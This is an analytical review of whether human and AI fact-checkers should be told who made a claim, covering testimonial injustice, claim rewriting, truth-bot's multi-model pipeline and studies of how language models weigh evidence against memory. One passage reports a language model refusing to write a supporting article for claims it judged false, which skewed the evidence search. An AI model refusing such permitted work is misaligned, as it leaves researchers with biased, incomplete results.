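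People may also be less suspicious of AI than of human fact-checkers. Hegemann showed 1,450 Republicans fictional posts endorsing real statements by Trump, most of which were false. Some posts carried a fact-check from independent fact-checkers, Community Notes or an AI. The AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with such posts (*AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, LSE USAPP blog, 2025), though people can stop sharing a post without changing their minds about it. In a three-month trial on X, raters of differing politics also preferred AI-written Community Notes to human ones (Li and Bakker, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026).

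A chatbot's perceived politics may affect whether people consult it more than whether they believe its answer. When He, Horne and Nevo let participants choose, 89 per cent of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64 per cent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The choice mattered because the right-leaning chatbot failed to recognise 14 to 20 per cent of true headlines as true, compared with 9 to 12 per cent for the left-leaning one. On X, Republicans already favour Grok and Democrats favour Perplexity. If a Republican and a Democrat each asked their party's preferred chatbot about the same post, they would get opposite verdicts about one time in seven, assuming that the posts both chatbots have rated are typical.

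## Should a fact-checker be told who is speaking?

Nearly all fact-checkers, human and automated, know who made a claim when they judge it. Draws and colleagues recommend hiding the speaker from crowd raters where possible, and editors or software developers could do the same for journalists and language models. The argument for hiding the speaker has three premises:

1. Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who makes it.
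2. Knowing who made a claim can change a judge's verdict.
3. A judge who doesn't know who made a claim can't react to that person.

If these are all correct, hiding the speaker's identity removes a source of error and has no drawback. The evidence that knowing the speaker's name changes verdicts is strong for ordinary people, mixed for language models and missing for professional fact-checkers.

There is also a moral case. In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) describes the wrong done when a hearer believes someone less than they deserve because of prejudice. Her example comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered Dickie Greenleaf, whom she was about to marry. Dickie's father dismisses her, saying, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He misses the truth and wrongs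 Marge by not treating her as someone who can know things. Prejudice can also give a speaker too much credibility, which Fricker calls a credibility excess.

A program that doubts a claim because a line cook posted it comes close to Fricker's example. Doubting a senator because of their party can be just as inaccurate, but senators have many other ways to be heard. Doubt based on an accurate record isn't prejudice. Fricker accepts that hearers need stereotypes to judge credibility quickly, and that using one can be proper or misleading depending on the stereotype.

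As Auerback (2021) explains in *Just How Testimonial, Epistemic, Or Correctable Is Testimonial Injustice?*, Fricker's own remedy is for hearers to learn to correct for their own prejudice, rather than to hide the speaker. It is hard to correct by the right amount, as people's apparent overcorrection for their opinion of Trump suggests. It is also harder for an editor to check how well a colleague has corrected for a speaker's name than to check that a file doesn't contain it.

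### Claims that need a speaker

Whether a claim is true is independent of who says it only once the claim's meaning is fixed. The meanings of "We cut taxes" and "For the past year, I was censored and muzzled" depend on who is speaking and when. A fact-checker who sees only the words has to guess the speaker or give no verdict.

In their paper on *AVeriTeC*, a dataset of 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) give examples of claims that lack details other than the speaker's identity. "Unemployment is rising" needs a place and a time, and "we have 21 million unemployed" needs a country. Sometimes a checker also needs the speaker's reasoning, which can be provided without identifying the speaker. "COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks" is hard to investigate without knowing the argument behind it, which is that manufacturers need a chemical extracted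 from sharks.

The usual solution is to rewrite the claim so that it makes sense alone. Deng, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024) found in *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* that this can also help checkers find evidence. But a rewrite can add too much, so *Molecular Facts* (2024) recommends adding as little as possible while giving the claim a single interpretation. If someone expands "Ann Jansson" to "Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer", the checker must also confirm that the evidence concerns the footballer. In politics, an unnecessary detail such as "the Vermont senator" can also reveal the speaker.

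*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes testing for missing context by asking whether adding it would change the verdict. This works for a date or a place but not for a speaker's name, because the name might change a biased judge's verdict without changing the claim's meaning. It would be better to ask whether the name changes what evidence would settle the claim. It does for "we cut taxes", since the checker needs to know which government's tax laws to read, but not for "unemployment in Ohio fell last year".

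A fact-checker can't assess some claims without knowing who made them. If a senator says "I was censored", the claim has to name the senator to make sense on its own, and all the evidence is about that senator. Hiding the speaker is therefore a better option for claims about budgets, crime or unemployment than for claims politicians make about themselves.

### When the speaker's record is the only evidence

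Suppose a senator describes what the president told her in a private meeting. There is no recording and the president won't comment. Her record of accuracy may be the best evidence anyone has. An ideal Bayesian listener would use that record, but a fact-checker can't use it without knowing who she is.

However, a published verdict has a different purpose from a private belief. A checker can report that the evidence doesn't settle the matter and leave readers, who can see the senator's name, to decide how far they trust her. If the checker has already used her record to reach the verdict, readers who apply their own opinion of her will count the record twice. Publishing the record separately from the verdict avoids this.

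Refusing to rely on reputation also disadvantages some speakers. A minister with a press office can usually produce a document, while a prison inmate or a junior employee may have only their word. If checkers rate every undocumented claim "unverifiable", people without documents will rarely get a "true". Yet prejudice does the most damage when evidence is weak, so letting checkers use the speaker's identity in these cases could easily harm the same people more.

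### What the words still give away

Removing the name doesn't always hide the speaker. Woon's participants identified the right speaker from the words alone about a fifth of the time, and the right party more often. Suppose a name moves ratings by 10 points, a correctly guessed name has the same effect as a printed one, and the effects of wrong guesses cancel out. Hiding the name would then remove about 8 of the 10 points, so it would still be worthwhile.

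People are probably easier to recognise from more material, so a checker who judges a whole speech may recognise the speaker even if no single sentence would identify them. *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (2026) notes that vocabulary and sentence structure can identify a person across several recordings even when software has disguised the voice. A language model's training data may also include a well-known claim along with the speaker's name and PolitiFact's rating.

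### Checking one claim in two steps

In a two-step procedure, one person uses the speaker's identity to work out what a claim means, and someone else then judges whether it is true. Nikki Haley's claim about Boeing, which PolitiFact's editors rated Half True in 2012, shows how this could work.

In the first step, a rewriter who knows the speaker and setting fills in the missing details. Haley was governor of South Carolina, so she meant that state, and she was speaking at the Republican convention in August 2012. The rewritten claim could be "By August 2012, the National Labor Relations Board had sued Boeing for opening a plant in South Carolina, and President Obama was responsible." The date is better than "by the 2012 Republican convention", which might give away her party.

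In the second step, a judge who hasn't seen Haley's name reads this sentence and the evidence, then decides whether "sued" is acceptable shorthand for the board's complaint. An editor restores the name before publication.

The judge might also choose Half True. But the rewriter can influence the result, because small changes in wording make a large difference.

| Rewritten wording | Likely effect on the verdict |
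|---|---|
| "took legal action against Boeing" | Makes the claim easier to accept |
| "filed a lawsuit against Boeing" | Makes this part of the claim false |
| "sued Boeing" | Leaves the decision to the judge |

The rewriter should therefore keep any disputed word and change only what the judge couldn't otherwise understand. Two rewriters with different politics could also check each other's versions.

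Schlichtkrull and colleagues used a similar division of labour to build AVeriTeC. One annotator added the missing context to each claim. Another wrote questions about it, answered them from the web and chose a provisional verdict. A third, who hadn't seen the original fact-check, then gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. The two verdicts differed for about a quarter of claims, and new annotators repeated the work on those. If the verdicts still differed, the researchers discarded the claim.

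AVeriTeC was designed to ensure that the evidence justified the verdict. In some older datasets it didn't, partly because verdicts rested on assumptions about the speaker. However, AVeriTeC records each speaker's name and lets annotators use it in their questions and answers, so it tests the division of labour but not the effect of hiding the name.

### How the speaker can influence the evidence

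Even if the judge doesn't know who the speaker is, the person or program gathering evidence might. Someone who expects a politician to be wrong may search for "Boeing lawsuit myth", while someone who trusts the politician may search for "labor board action against Boeing". The judge would then see different evidence depending on who made the claim.

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested how much a slanted search matters. Their system prompts a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write an imaginary fact-checking article and then searches for real documents that resemble it. For each of 500 claims, they told the model to write one article supporting the claim, one refuting it and one giving both sides.

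The researchers measured the overlap between the supporting and refuting searches using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of documents two searches share divided by the number of different documents they find in total. It was 0.42, so if both searches returned the same number of documents, about 59 per cent of what each found also turned up in the other. The verdicts changed much less than the evidence. But the model sometimes refused to write a supporting article for a claim it judged false, which tilted the search against that claim. The researchers slanted the searches directly and didn't test whether a speaker's name would do the same.

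A small project called truth-bot withholds the speaker's name when it checks political speeches. One language model picks out the sentences worth checking, and other models search for evidence from the period of the speech. Claude Opus 4.8 then proposes a verdict, and Grok 4.3 judges the same evidence independently. If they disagree, GPT-5.5 decides. The developers withhold the name from the model that selects sentences and from the three judges, but they acknowledge that a claim's wording may reveal it. They don't mention withholding it from the models that search.

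The developers also exclude fact-checking sites from the evidence so that the judges can't repeat PolitiFact's rating. When a private individual tells a personal story that has no public record, the system labels it "Anecdote" instead of guessing. But it does not rewrite claims before grading them, so the judges could receive "we cut taxes" with nothing to identify "we". The developers do not report comparing verdicts with and without the speaker's name, so the benefit of hiding it is unknown.

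Even if the speaker is hidden, a fact-checker must still decide whose evidence to trust. truth-bot ranks government statistics highest and party websites and agencies' press releases lowest. This is usually sensible, but it means that a president's claim about jobs would be tested mainly against figures from the president's own administration.

### Can better evidence replace the cue?

Improving the evidence might achieve more than hiding the speaker's name, if good evidence leaves a judge with little reason to care who is speaking. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested how much better evidence helps. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked, and asked them to rate each claim on PolitiFact's six-point scale or answer "not enough information".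 The models date from 2024 and early 2025. In some tests they also supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, retrieved from a database of about 24,000.

They measured performance with macro F1. For each rating, precision is the share of a model's uses of that rating that match PolitiFact's, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

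For instance, when GPT-4o Search, a model with web access, received six summaries, 100 per cent of its "Pants on Fire" verdicts were correct, to the nearest per cent, but it found only 64 per cent of the claims with that rating. Its F1 for the rating, which combines these two percentages, was 0.78. Its macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for all six ratings and weights each equally however rare the rating, was 0.92.

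| Model | Macro F1 without summaries | With six summaries | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 | 241% |
| o1 (a reasoning model) | 0.38 | 0.91 | 142% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 | 173% |
| GPT-4o Search | 0.76 | 0.92 | 21% |

Across all the tests, the summaries raised macro F1 by an average of 233 per cent. The percentage is so high partly because most models started from very low scores.

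A more serious problem is that every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. For 98 per cent of claims, the six summaries supplied included the right one, so a model could score well by finding it and copying the rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models can match evidence to the correct rating when they have good information, but their experiment doesn't separate that ability from copying. It also can't show that a model would judge a new claim well, because no fact-check of that claim would exist yet.

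They also did not test whether the speaker's identity matters less when a model has evidence. They always told the models who had made the claim, "to assist you", and included the speaker's name when searching the database. If PolitiFact were biased against some speakers, a model that copied its ratings would reproduce the bias even if it were not given the speaker's name.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that when GPT-4o Search had no summaries and found its own sources, it linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46 per cent of its answers. The sources that OpenAI's search models cited leaned left, even after the researchers removed PolitiFact. Nearly 99 per cent of the sources were generally credible according to NewsGuard, which rates news sites. The slant could come from the models, the search software or a real difference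 in reliability between left- and right-leaning sites.

### Evidence or memory

Good evidence can replace a speaker cue only if the judge uses it. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do so in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They removed the sentences a model had cited and asked it again. A model that relies on the evidence should then switch to "not enough information". The table shows how much of their original accuracy models kept on FEVER, the dataset of claims drawn from Wikipedia. Lower figures mean a model depended more on the evidence.

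| Model | After one removal | After four removals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also trained on cases with the evidence removed | 1% | 0% |

Some of the accuracy that remained after the first removal may be legitimate, because other sentences in the document could support the same verdict. Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama very accurate on FEVER, but its verdicts hardly depended on whether the evidence was there. Training on cases with the evidence removed fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy on FEVER. But on a set of climate claims, accuracy was 75 per cent after this training, compared with 84 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because the model had often been right when it relied on memory.

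Models can also keep a wrong verdict after being given correct evidence. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, repeatedly asked seven models about claims from PolitiFact and other collections without giving them evidence. They counted a model as confident if its verdict never changed. When models were confidently wrong, correct evidence changed their verdict only 25 to 44 per cent of the time. When they were confidently right, they kept their verdict despite false evidence 30 to 72 per cent of the time. GPT-4o mini changed 60 per cent of its confident correct answers when given false evidence, but only 25 per cent of its confident wrong ones when given correct evidence.

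These are small or older models, and the largest Llama model that Sun and colleagues tested did much better than the smaller ones. The high scores in DeVerna's experiment may not conflict with these results, because the models there read summaries that ended with the verdict, which left them little to weigh. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), models settled many claims from memory, and their accuracy with evidence depended on how the prompt arranged it.

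A model that uses what it learned in training to judge a claim could also use the speaker's reputation. Deleting a senator's name from the prompt won't prevent this if the model has already learned that the senator made the claim and that fact-checkers rated it false. Tests of speaker-blind checking should therefore use claims made after the model's training data ends.

Researchers could present each of these claims in four versions, with or without the speaker's name and with weak or strong evidence, and leave fact-checkers' verdicts out of the evidence. If the name changed verdicts only when the evidence was weak, improving the evidence would bring most of the benefit of hiding the name. Researchers would also need to control for random variation and irrelevant details, as in AlDahoul and Zaki's tests.
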